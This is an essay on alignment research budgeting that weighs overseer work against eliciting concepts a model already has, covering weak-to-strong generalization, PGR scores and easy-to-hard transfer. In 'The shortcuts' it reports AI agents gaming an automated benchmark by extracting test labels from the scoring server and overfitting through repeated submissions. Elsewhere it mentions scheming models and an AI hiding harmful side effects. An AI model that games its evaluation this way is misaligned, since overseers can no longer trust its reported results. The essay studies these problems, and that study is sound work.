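# Research priorities if alignment supervision points at concepts a model already has

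## What the pointing view claims and what a research budget has to decide

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the practical work concerns supervision, in which an overseer judges a model's outputs and the developer trains the model on those judgments. The overseer may be a person, another model, or a procedure that combines the two. As models grow more capable, their outputs become harder for overseers to judge. Some researchers therefore try to build better overseers. Others suspect that a capable model already represents much of what an overseer is trying to convey, such as the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and they look for ways to make the model use it.

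A research lead or funder with a fixed staff has to divide it between overseer work and elicitation work. Overseer work makes judgments of model outputs more accurate. It includes debate (two models argue opposite sides before a judge), critics (models that point out faults in another model's answer) and other AI-assisted review. Elicitation work tries to get a model to use or reveal what it already represents. It includes training on flawed labels, methods that need no labels, and the study of a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers often study activations with a probe, a small classifier that reads one concept off them.

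Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) puts one line of elicitation work at between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents, so a single employer could change its size noticeably by moving five people. Funders have also encouraged this work before. When Burns, Leike and colleagues announced OpenAI's first results in that line in *Weak to strong generalization*, they also launched a $10 million grants programme for work on aligning superhuman AI and said they were especially keen to support research of this kind.

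### How developers train a model, and where human judgment gives out

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict how a piece of text continues. This stage, called pretraining, uses a huge collection of books, articles, code and web discussions and produces a base model. Predicting text well demands a good deal of the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which a man writes a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, it needs some model of his motives.

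A base model continues text and does not readily follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human evaluators rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Since people cannot rate millions of outputs, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and stand in for the raters.

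All this works well while the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper behind the grants programme, describes a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person could reliably say whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The developer could still collect ratings, but they would depend on how the code looked to the raters, so training would reward code for looking right.

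One approach is to strengthen the judgment until the judge is again more capable than the model, as ordinary machine learning assumes. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and it is the core of overseer work. The alternative is to leave the judge weak and train the model to generalize correctly from imperfect labels. Ansh, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, treats these as separate approaches to the same problem, training a model well when people have trouble evaluating the labels.

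### The pointing view

Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model should already have good representations of the tasks that matter for alignment, so a weak supervisor need not teach it anything new and has only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". For example, a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether that code follows the user's instructions. They acknowledge the concern that the strong model might learn only its supervisor's mistakes, since naive training teaches the student to copy the supervisor's labels, errors included. In their experiments, large models trained on labels from small models did better than the small models, though worse than they would have done with ground truth, the correct labels that the researchers held back for scoring. They call this effect weak-to-strong generalization.

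The pointing view generalizes that argument. It holds that supervision mainly selects a concept the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. Such a concept is latent, meaning the model represents the distinction internally whether or not its outputs show it. Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, uses truth as the example. Developers train a model on questions people can answer, though some of the answers are wrong, and hope it generalizes "truth" to questions nobody can answer.

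As a toy example, suppose a model already represents 1,000 distinctions that a set of labels might be about, and each labelled example rules out half of those remaining. Ten examples are then enough to identify the right one, since 2^10 is 1,024. If one label in five is wrong at random, each label carries a little over a quarter of the information of a clean one, so the task takes at least about 36 labels. Teaching the distinction from nothing would take far more. Collecting more labels doesn't correct systematic mistakes, however. If the labeller marks every confident-sounding answer as true, then "sounds confident" fits the labels better than "is true" does, and more labels strengthen the evidence for the wrong distinction. Burns and colleagues note that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

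The idea was in circulation before the OpenAI paper. Two months earlier a forum post, *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), described RLHF as pointing to areas in a model's learned space of meanings. Because those meanings are already fairly well formed, a limited set of human judgments can define a complex set of desired responses. (The post's author did not think RLHF a promising approach to alignment by itself.)

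A more recent version concerns character. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, or characters with distinct traits, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into separate features. An autoencoder fitted to a base model typically still works on the same model after its assistant training, which suggests that this training leaves the model's concepts largely in place.

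"Refines" is a weaker claim than "selects", and it may need to be weakened further. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, adds the caveat that longer and more intensive post-training may make models less persona-like, and that post-training had already grown substantially in scale during 2025. The pointing view fits best where pretraining supplies most of what a model represents, so a research lead who adopts it for today's models is also betting on how developers will train future ones.

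### The pointers problem

The pointing view has a more pessimistic precursor in *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020). Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place unnoticed in an obscure country. The person would much prefer the world without it, but sees no sign of it in the pictures and ranks the two about equally. Occasionally a picture includes a news broadcast showing a mass grave, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

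Wentworth illustrates the difficulty with an idealized agent that has a model of the world made of many variables, X, and a utility function u(X) that gives the value of each state of affairs. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them from what it sees and never observes them directly. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so its behaviour depends on its estimate of u(X), not on u(X) itself. A person's ranking or rating likewise reflects an estimate, but the person cares about the actual state of the world. They want other people to be happy, not just to look happy.

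To serve this agent, an AI must therefore work out what, in the world or in its own world-model, corresponds to the agent's latent variables. This is the pointers problem, and it includes the question of what "corresponds" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to a variable. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and better measurement won't help because ghosts don't exist. Trees are an easier case because the concept picks out a repeated pattern with predictive power that an alien with a very different world-model could also recognize. Wentworth considered the problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time of writing, and *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026) still lists it as open, under value learning.

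By comparison, the pointing view looks like a bet that most of the matching happens as a by-product of pretraining on human writing. A model that has learned to predict what people write about honesty has probably had to form something close to their concept of it. Burns and colleagues cite another relevant conjecture of Wentworth's, that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" which are easier to elicit. The bet is more plausible for concepts that people write about constantly than for ones that matter only to systems beyond human ability.

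How much a pointer has to contain depends on the mind it is for. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined several aliens who all fully understand human happiness. One already obeys any command it understands, so a precise English phrase is enough. Another responds to conditioning and needs a few labelled examples. Another can be changed only through neurosurgery, so the pointer is a particular cluster of neurons. Wentworth answered that the task in every case is still to pick out the intended thing and nothing else. For a language model, the corresponding pointers are prompts, labels and interventions on activations, and most elicitation work falls under one of these. No one knows in advance which of them a given model will need for a given concept, so an elicitation team has reason to work on more than one.

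### Four claims that can fail separately

The pointing view is easier to test and budget for when split into four claims: the model has the concept, weak supervision can reach it, the supervision method picks out that concept rather than a look-alike, and the model then acts on it. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41% (0.8⁴), and so should expect at least one to fail even while thinking each one likely.

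**The concept is present.** The evidence from code and from transferred features supports this for ordinary concepts. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, agrees that it holds for "helpful" and "harmless", and broadly accepts the persona account. He objects that no pretraining corpus contains a kind superintelligence. Heavy reinforcement learning would have to stretch a human-like persona into something the model has no example of, by a process quite unlike the way people would choose to grow, and he sees no reason why the values should stay the same. One reader replied that traits which training has already strengthened would probably persist as the model became more capable, because it would never have to start afresh and guess how a superintelligence behaves. The exchange leaves open which other concepts are present, which is a good reason to ask about each one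 separately.

Experiments on today's models may also make the claim look stronger than it is, because the models' pretraining data include a great deal of human work at the level the researchers then test for. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* (2026) considers testing the claim directly by filtering one virtue out of the training data and seeing whether alignment training can recover it. The author could not think of a virtue self-contained enough to filter, and instead suggests "Pessimal Pretraining", in which researchers would pretrain a model on as much misaligned data as possible and then see how aligned they could make it.

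**Weak supervision can reach a concept the model already has.** A concept can be present in the activations even when training on flawed labels fails to elicit it. Burns and colleagues had their poorest results in reward modelling, the task closest to actual alignment practice. They also warn that superhuman knowledge might be more deeply latent than anything they tested, because the model would never have read text that displayed it. If the model has the concept but weak supervision can't reach it, the concept remains available to methods that use no labels, or to a better teacher.

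**The method picks out the intended concept and not a similar one.** Suppose developers use human labels to train a model to report what is true. "What a human rater would call true" fits those labels at least as well, and better wherever the raters are wrong. The two concepts give nearly the same answers on questions people can check, so a high score there does little to show which one the model is reporting. They differ on the questions nobody can check, which are the ones the method is meant for. The under-the-radar genocide is a small example of this failure. Here too, current experiments are probably easier than future cases will be. A strong model may have no existing representation of a small model's errors, but later models will very likely have prominent representations of human behaviour. Burns and colleagues call this imitation saliency, and expect it to make simple imitation of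 the supervisor harder to avoid.

**The model acts on it.** A model can understand a request without having it as a goal. In Wentworth's example, developers have trained an AI to maximize how often he pushes a button, and he promises to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means, but it will still hand over a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after he pushes the button. Some evidence suggests that representations can drive behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers injected features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm into a model's activations and the Assistant began to behave accordingly. But because the researchers intervened on the features directly, the result doesn't show whether ordinary training ties behaviour to the intended concept, or whether the tie holds on long tasks with a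 strong incentive to cheat.

The table lists how each claim would affect the value of research. The entries are inferences from the arguments above, and nobody has measured these effects.

| Claim | Worth more if it holds | Worth less if it holds | Worth more if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | Elicitation work of every kind | Large labelling efforts meant to teach the concept | Overseer work, because supervision must then teach; changes to pretraining data |
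| Weak supervision can reach it | Training on weak or easy labels | Raising overseer accuracy across the board | Label-free methods and probes; stronger overseers |
| The method lands on it and not on a look-alike | Use of the elicited concept on questions nobody can check | Repeated audits of what training selected | Study of representations; overseers for the cases where the candidates disagree |
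| The model acts on it | Elicited concepts as training targets | Close monitoring of behaviour | Overseers that watch what the model does; research on how goals form in training |

The last column lists overseer work in every row and elicitation work in the two middle rows, where the model has the concept but it is hard to elicit or recognize. If the concept is missing, nearly all the value shifts to work on overseers and pretraining. All elicitation work therefore depends on the model having the concept, and it would be worth running a cheap test for one important concept before hiring for the rest of that work.

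### Why "the concept is there" does not mean "overseers matter less"

Better judges of a model's outputs may be worth funding even if the model already has the relevant concept. They would be a waste if an overseer's only job were to teach the concept, but an overseer may also supply the signal that selects it, check whether the selection worked, and provide the reward that ties the model's behaviour to it.

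In the toy calculation, random errors in the supervision signal added a few dozen labels to the number needed, while systematic errors permanently selected the wrong concept. An overseer who makes fewer systematic errors is therefore valuable even if the model represents the concept perfectly. Removing a shared bias, such as a preference for confident answers, improves selection more than raising average accuracy by a few points.

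The check matters because elicitation is hardest to verify where people most want to use it. Leike writes that applying weak-to-strong methods to tasks without ground truth means taking a "leap of faith on generalization", which he dislikes. A superhuman model should be able to tell when its developers are relying on faith, so that would be a natural time for it to turn on them. One combination he suggests is to train a model with weak-to-strong methods and then have people with AI assistants look for problems in its behaviour. Ansh has a related doubt about scheming models, which deliberately work against their evaluators. He finds it unclear how anyone could gain much confidence that weak-to-strong techniques work on them, but he doesn't think this problem is fatal.

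A developer who has elicited a model's concept of honesty may want to use it as a reward to train an agent. Training would then reward any output that scores as honest, including outputs that are not. Leike said that whether such a reward model is robust under optimization is an important question that he and his colleagues had not yet studied. Until someone answers it for the particular model being used, an independent judge of the agent's behaviour remains useful.

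Whether success in elicitation lowers the value of overseer work depends on how the two combine. Leike allows that either one could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. In that case they are substitutes, and progress on one weakens the case for funding the other. In practice he expects a mixture, and he gives rough figures for systems up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute (each order is a factor of ten). Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one order. Because judging an answer is easier than producing it, evaluation should cover at least one or two more, and scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two. He calls the numbers illustrative, and they are little better than guesses. On these figures, a second order of magnitude from elicitation would reduce the overseers' share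 to one at most, and might remove it. The signal and the check, however, are complements, because better elicitation gives developers more reason to use a model on tasks that need both.

For a research lead, this split affects whom to hire next. If a team has a strong elicitation method but can't tell whether it found truth or the rater's opinion, its next researcher should probably build an overseer who can judge the disputed cases. A team whose reviewers catch most errors, but at great expense, has more to gain from a method that generalizes from few labels. Ansh recommends that researchers treat the two as one research direction and compare any technique from one side with baselines from the other. The natural test is to withhold ground truth in some domain, let each team use any mix of methods, and score the results. Both kinds of work depend on such tests, so the budget needs a separate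 line for the time of the person who builds them.

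## Measuring how far weak or easy labels reach

A test that withholds ground truth needs a task with known answers and an overseer that is worse at the task than the model. The easiest such overseer to obtain is a smaller model. Burns and colleagues used one in their experiments, and much later work follows their procedure.

### Running the test

1. Choose a task with reliable labels and split the training data in half. Fine-tune the small model on the first half, using ground truth. Its accuracy on a separate test set is the weak performance.
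2. Let the small model label the second half. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. Its test accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on ground truth for the same examples. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with the labels.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

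PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones, 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a negative value means it did worse.

PGR is unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy shifts PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.25 when it is 4 points.

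A useful fourth measurement is the large model's accuracy without fine-tuning. Suppose the model in the example above already scores 75% from a plain prompt. PGR is still 0.6, but training on the weak labels has made the model worse. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model before fine-tuning, and they criticize the OpenAI paper for omitting this comparison. The criticism is a little harsh, since Burns and colleagues did try plain prompting on seven language tasks, but their headline PGR figures don't take those results into account.

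### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They ran the test on 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
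|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which took the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

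Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks, but less on chess for a given supervisor. Training through intermediate models helped on chess because it replaced one wide gap between supervisor and student with several narrow ones. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

The confidence loss changes the student's training target. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives a version in which the target is a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own prediction after rounding to 0 or 1, usually with equal weights. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student leans clearly towards "correct", so its prediction rounds to 1. The target is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which trains the student towards "correct" even though the weak label favours "incorrect".

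The confidence loss helps only if the student's own predictions are better than the teacher's labels. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise the much larger open model Qwen-14B. The confidence loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on science questions, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, so the student finished below its teacher. Their own method trains the student to predict whether it knows an answer, and relies on weak labels only where it probably doesn't. It reached a PGR of 0.65 on the science questions and 0.15 on BoolQ, though the predictor needs ground truth from another dataset. *Trust Functions* (2026) is also about learning when to trust the weak teacher.

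Burns and colleagues found direct signs that students copy their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.05 to PGR on reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, but identifying that moment requires ground truth. More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did.

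They also tested whether the model's activations contained the intended distinction. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, averaged 72% accuracy when trained on ground truth, against 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth. The probe reached 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with ground truth. So the flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier to read from the activations, as the pointing view predicts, although fitting the probe still required correct labels.

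### The weak result on reward modelling

The reward-modelling result matters most for alignment. In that task, the student learns to predict which of two replies people prefer. If it copies a mistake from its supervisor, reinforcement learning will teach the assistant to exploit that mistake. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, so even a high PGR would not have shown whether this happens.

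Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results among their open questions. One possible explanation is that "correct answer" is a sharp distinction in a pretrained model, while "the reply these raters preferred" mixes accuracy, tone, length and much else. The extra training in the last row of the table gives this some support. It used the text of the conversations, including the replies that raters liked least, and ignored the preferences. Together with ideal stopping it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the results on the other tasks. Practice on relevant text seems to have made the distinction more prominent without teaching the model which reply was better. (Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may also have picked up some ability that its weak supervisor could not have given it.)

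A high score on science questions is little evidence that weak labels can convey honesty or helpfulness.

### Why plain fine-tuning copies the teacher

Somerstep and colleagues' theory of this copying is close to the pointing view. They describe the strong model as a weighted mixture of concepts, each a different way of responding. Aligning the model means moving all the weight to one concept. The weak model already uses the right concept, but badly.

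In one example, a small model told to talk like a pirate was asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in a pirate's voice that John Wayne did, but the actor was Paul Newman. The student should learn the pirate voice from this answer without learning the factual error.

In the mathematical version each concept is a linear function. Training pulls the student towards the weak labels and also back towards the original strong model, with a strength η for the second pull. Write B_weak for the squared bias of the weak model (how far its systematic errors put it from the target) and B_strong for that of the untuned strong model. The student's expected squared error is then at least

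B_weak / (1 + η)² + η² B_strong / (1 + η)²

plus a further term that is never negative. With η at 0, the student inherits all of the weak model's bias. Raising η replaces some of that with the strong model's own bias, which comes from not yet favouring the right concept. If both biases equal 1, the best choice is η = 1, and the error is still at least 0.5 however many weak labels the developer collects.

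Their alternative uses the weak labels only to identify the concept. The researcher puts several weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, has it write new answers to the training questions, and fine-tunes it on those answers. With the pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman and kept the pirate voice. In the theory, the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. For a biased teacher, the rate depends on the square of the overlap between its version of the concept and the true one, so halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the same error.

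The experiments mostly support this. In one, Llama-2-7B was the teacher and GPT-4o-mini was the student, and another model scored the student's answers to a truthfulness test from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. Training on the refined labels gave scores of 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Training through an intermediate model gave 3.8 and 8.4, so the student had learned the teacher's errors along with the style. A stand-in for the confidence loss gave 7.9 and 2.4, so the student had kept its knowledge but learned little of the style. On mathematics problems, training on weak labels often left GPT-3.5-Turbo worse than before training, while refined labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini improved only slightly in mathematics, even with refined labels.

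The proof assumes that the right concept is already in the mixture and that the weak model's errors don't favor any of the wrong concepts. A research lead should check both assumptions before relying on it. A rater who prefers confident answers breaks the second, because their errors favor the concept "sounds confident". The theory shows that a student can outperform a teacher whose errors don't favor a wrong concept, but it doesn't cover a teacher who consistently favors one that resembles the right concept, so research on overseers has to establish which kind of teacher a team has.

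### Anthropic's automated study

The largest reported gain on this test came from AI agents in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise the larger Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task, a form of reward modelling, was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. It resembles the task on which OpenAI's students had done worst.

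Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. They trained the student on all the weak labels, on only the confident ones, and on labels it produced itself without supervision. They also trained it to write critiques that would help the weak teacher judge better, which is a form of oversight. The best PGR was 0.23.

They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and all nine shared a forum for their findings. A remote server held the test labels and returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97. (What such automation does to the division of staff is a matter for the worked budget.)

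How these methods work bears on the pointing view. One scored 0.93 by using contrast-consistent search to look for a truth-like direction in the activations without labels, then giving more weight to training examples where that direction agreed with the weak label. Another scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of similar texts. A third scored 0.68 by training first on the labels the teacher was most confident about. The first two use the strong model's own representations to choose or weight the training examples. If the scores are sound, they suggest that the four-billion-parameter model already had most of what it needed for the task, and that training on the weak labels alone was a poor way to draw it out.

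#### The shortcuts

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. On a coding task, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups tended to be correct. Others wrote tests and ran the code. Some extracted test labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

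Repeated scoring is harder to correct for. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and in an extreme case one tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. Suppose random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one accuracy point. The best of 100 otherwise identical runs will then look about 2.5 points better than the average. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 10 points, that alone adds 0.25 to PGR. The actual inflation could be smaller or larger, but 0.97 is best read as an upper estimate. Limiting submissions eliminated the shortcuts only when the limits were very tight, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

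#### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Results on new tasks are better evidence, because nobody had selected the methods for them. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not add or remove parts. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was about double the human-tuned baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. They attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

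They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call it the agents' most effective. The research post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, well below the best. The trial is therefore less informative about the 0.97 result than the headlines suggested.

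#### Was it an elicitation failure?

Wen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4 had the relevant knowledge but that they failed to draw it out. This is plausible given their method, which prompts the untrained strong model to choose between replies A and B, using several wordings and both orders. The method treats the strength of the model's preference as a prior and combines it with the weak label by Bayes' rule.

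Suppose the weak label favours A, and the teacher is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance, the combined probability of A is about 21%, so the method overturns the label. If the strong model gives B only 52%, the combined probability of A is 68% and the label stands. The researchers report that the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They measured those preferences only from the model's choice of a single letter, without letting it reason first or scoring whole replies.

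So the account explains why the method did nothing, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge was there. Sonnet 4's preferences might have been weak because the two replies were close, or because "helpful" in that dataset meant something the model didn't represent as one distinction. The production labels might also have been good enough to leave little room for improvement. The published gain is in accuracy points, without the gap needed to convert it to a PGR. One would expect a method that depends on the strong model's untrained judgment to work better on a more capable model, but it worked on a four-billion-parameter model and failed on a production system.

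Fairly inexpensive experiments could settle the matter. The researchers could repeat the scoring after letting the model reason, and see whether its preferences become stronger and more accurate. They could also fine-tune it on a few hundred carefully checked labels. If accuracy jumped, the concept was probably already present and the prompt had failed to elicit it. If accuracy rose only slowly as labels were added, the model was more likely learning the distinction from them. A third option is to run the agents' best method in place of the one the researchers chose. Until someone runs these experiments, the explanation is reasonable but untested. Even if it is right, it is only partly good news for the pointing view, because a concept that experts with full access to the model could not elicit at the first attempt still costs money to reach.

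### Easy labels instead of weak ones

A developer can avoid wrong labels by labelling only the questions people find easy and hoping the model generalizes to the rest. How well this works depends on how far beyond the easy questions the model generalizes.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy labels generalize well to hard questions. They used four question-answering datasets that range from primary-school science to university mathematics and physics, and defined difficulty mostly in human terms, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Their score resembles PGR, but its zero point is the untrained strong model, which addresses the objection from Somerstep and colleagues. For Llama-2-70B, easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that hard examples gave.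 Ten examples in the prompt were often enough to achieve this. So few examples are unlikely to teach university physics, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicit knowledge the model already has.

The effect weakened as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On university-level questions, examples from 8th-grade science (about age 13) recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from 3rd grade (about age 8) recovered 57%.

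When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same amount on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. The same was true on university-level questions when labellers mislabelled 10% of easy items and 20% of hard ones.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, rather than from human data. Their statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, gives each question a difficulty β and each language model an ability θ, and sets the chance of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). A language model one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one a unit below has a 27% chance. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty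 levels, fine-tuned on one level at a time and tested on the other nine.

Training helped most on neighbouring difficulty levels and less on more distant ones, and at wide gaps accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On one science benchmark, training produced almost no gain at any level. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen models transferred moderately well and Llama models mostly didn't. Kordi and colleagues also found that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models were only weakly related on most of the datasets. They argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer because their "hard" sets included questions that were easy for models.

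The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues compared easy data with hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compared each kind of data with no training. Training on easy data can do nearly as well as training on hard data even when neither improves the model much. Hase and colleagues also got their main results from a base model, whereas Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already had instruction training. If supervision mostly selects a concept, the instruction training had probably already selected "give the correct answer", so we would expect small gains. Kordi and colleagues also retrained every parameter for five passes over quite small sets (a tenth of 1,319 questions, for the grade-school mathematics), which could damage a model as well as teach it.

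That doesn't explain everything in the later paper. If easy labels only taught the model to answer correctly, it shouldn't matter much whether they came from level 1 or level 6. The steady decline with distance suggests that the training also taught something specific to the level. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that a mathematics model did worse when trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, or the reverse, and that training on the full range worked best.

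Difficulty for humans is the more relevant measure for deciding what human overseers need to label, and by that measure the evidence favours using easy labels when the gap in difficulty is moderate. The results from Kordi and colleagues are a reason for caution when the gap is large, because a model may have no answer to elicit on a question that thousands of models get wrong. A team that relies on easy labels should therefore spread them over as wide a range of difficulty as its labellers can manage, and buy enough hard labels to measure where the transfer stops.

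### What a result should do to the budget

PGR can be used to roughly compare the benefits of overseer work and elicitation work. The student's accuracy equals weak + PGR × (ceiling − weak), so if PGR stays the same, one more point of overseer accuracy adds 1 − PGR points to the student's. In the opening example, where PGR is 0.6 and the gap is 20 points, one more point of overseer accuracy adds 0.4 points, while raising PGR by 0.1 adds 2, as much as making the overseer's labels five points more accurate. At a PGR of 0.1, about what OpenAI saw on reward modelling, each point of overseer accuracy adds 0.9 points to the student's.

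Lang and colleagues ran the same student with two supervisors, which allows a check of the formula. Replacing GPT-2 with the better Qwen-1.8B raised the supervisor's accuracy on science questions by 19 points and the student's by 10, with PGR near 0.45 both times. On BoolQ, the supervisor improved by 14 points and the student by 15, because PGR also rose, from 0.04 to 0.18. A better supervisor can therefore sometimes improve the student more than the formula implies.

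A good result should change how a team spends its money only if it comes from the team's own task, beats the untrained strong model, and holds on a dataset and a pair of models that weren't used to choose the method. The team can then reasonably stop paying for more accurate labels on every example and spend the savings on elicitation and on cases where a look-alike concept would give different answers. The Anthropic study doesn't yet meet that standard, but it justifies paying for a replication, which at the study's reported cost would be cheap compared with a researcher's salary.

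A bad result needs a diagnosis first, because a low PGR can have several causes. The readings below are inferences from the experiments above.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Where the money should go |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is barely above the weak supervisor | The model lacks the concept or the ability | Overseers and changes to pretraining |
| The ceiling is high, and the student repeats its supervisor's errors | Imitation | Removing systematic errors from the labels; refined labels |
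| The ceiling is high, and the student makes different errors | The concept is present but not prominent | Label-free methods and probes; extra training on relevant text |
| The untrained model beats the student | The labels do damage | Better prompting; a pause in weak-label training |

The small-model setup can mislead in both directions. The Anthropic student had only eight times as many parameters as its teacher, and results at such a narrow gap may not hold at a wider one. On chess, OpenAI saw PGR fall from above 0.4 to near zero as the gap widened. Small models can also make a good method look ineffective. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their models, but they think these methods might work on more capable models.

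One known weakness is that the student may have read human answers to similar tasks in pretraining. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise an image model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than its teacher. No experiment so far addresses as well the worry that future models will easily imitate human errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having people with little knowledge of a subject, such as 3rd-grade children, supervise the strongest available models, to check whether the results look similar. A team could do this with adult novices and a few hundred questions that experts have already answered, and should do so before using a PGR from two language models to decide how many overseers to employ.

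## Eliciting a concept without labels and reading it from activations

Weak labels and easy labels both record people's judgments, so a model that learns from them may pick up what people believe rather than what is true. Some researchers try to avoid this ambiguity by using no labels and looking for answers that are consistent with each other. Others train probes on the model's activations, hoping that the activations track the truth even when the output doesn't.

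### The human simulator

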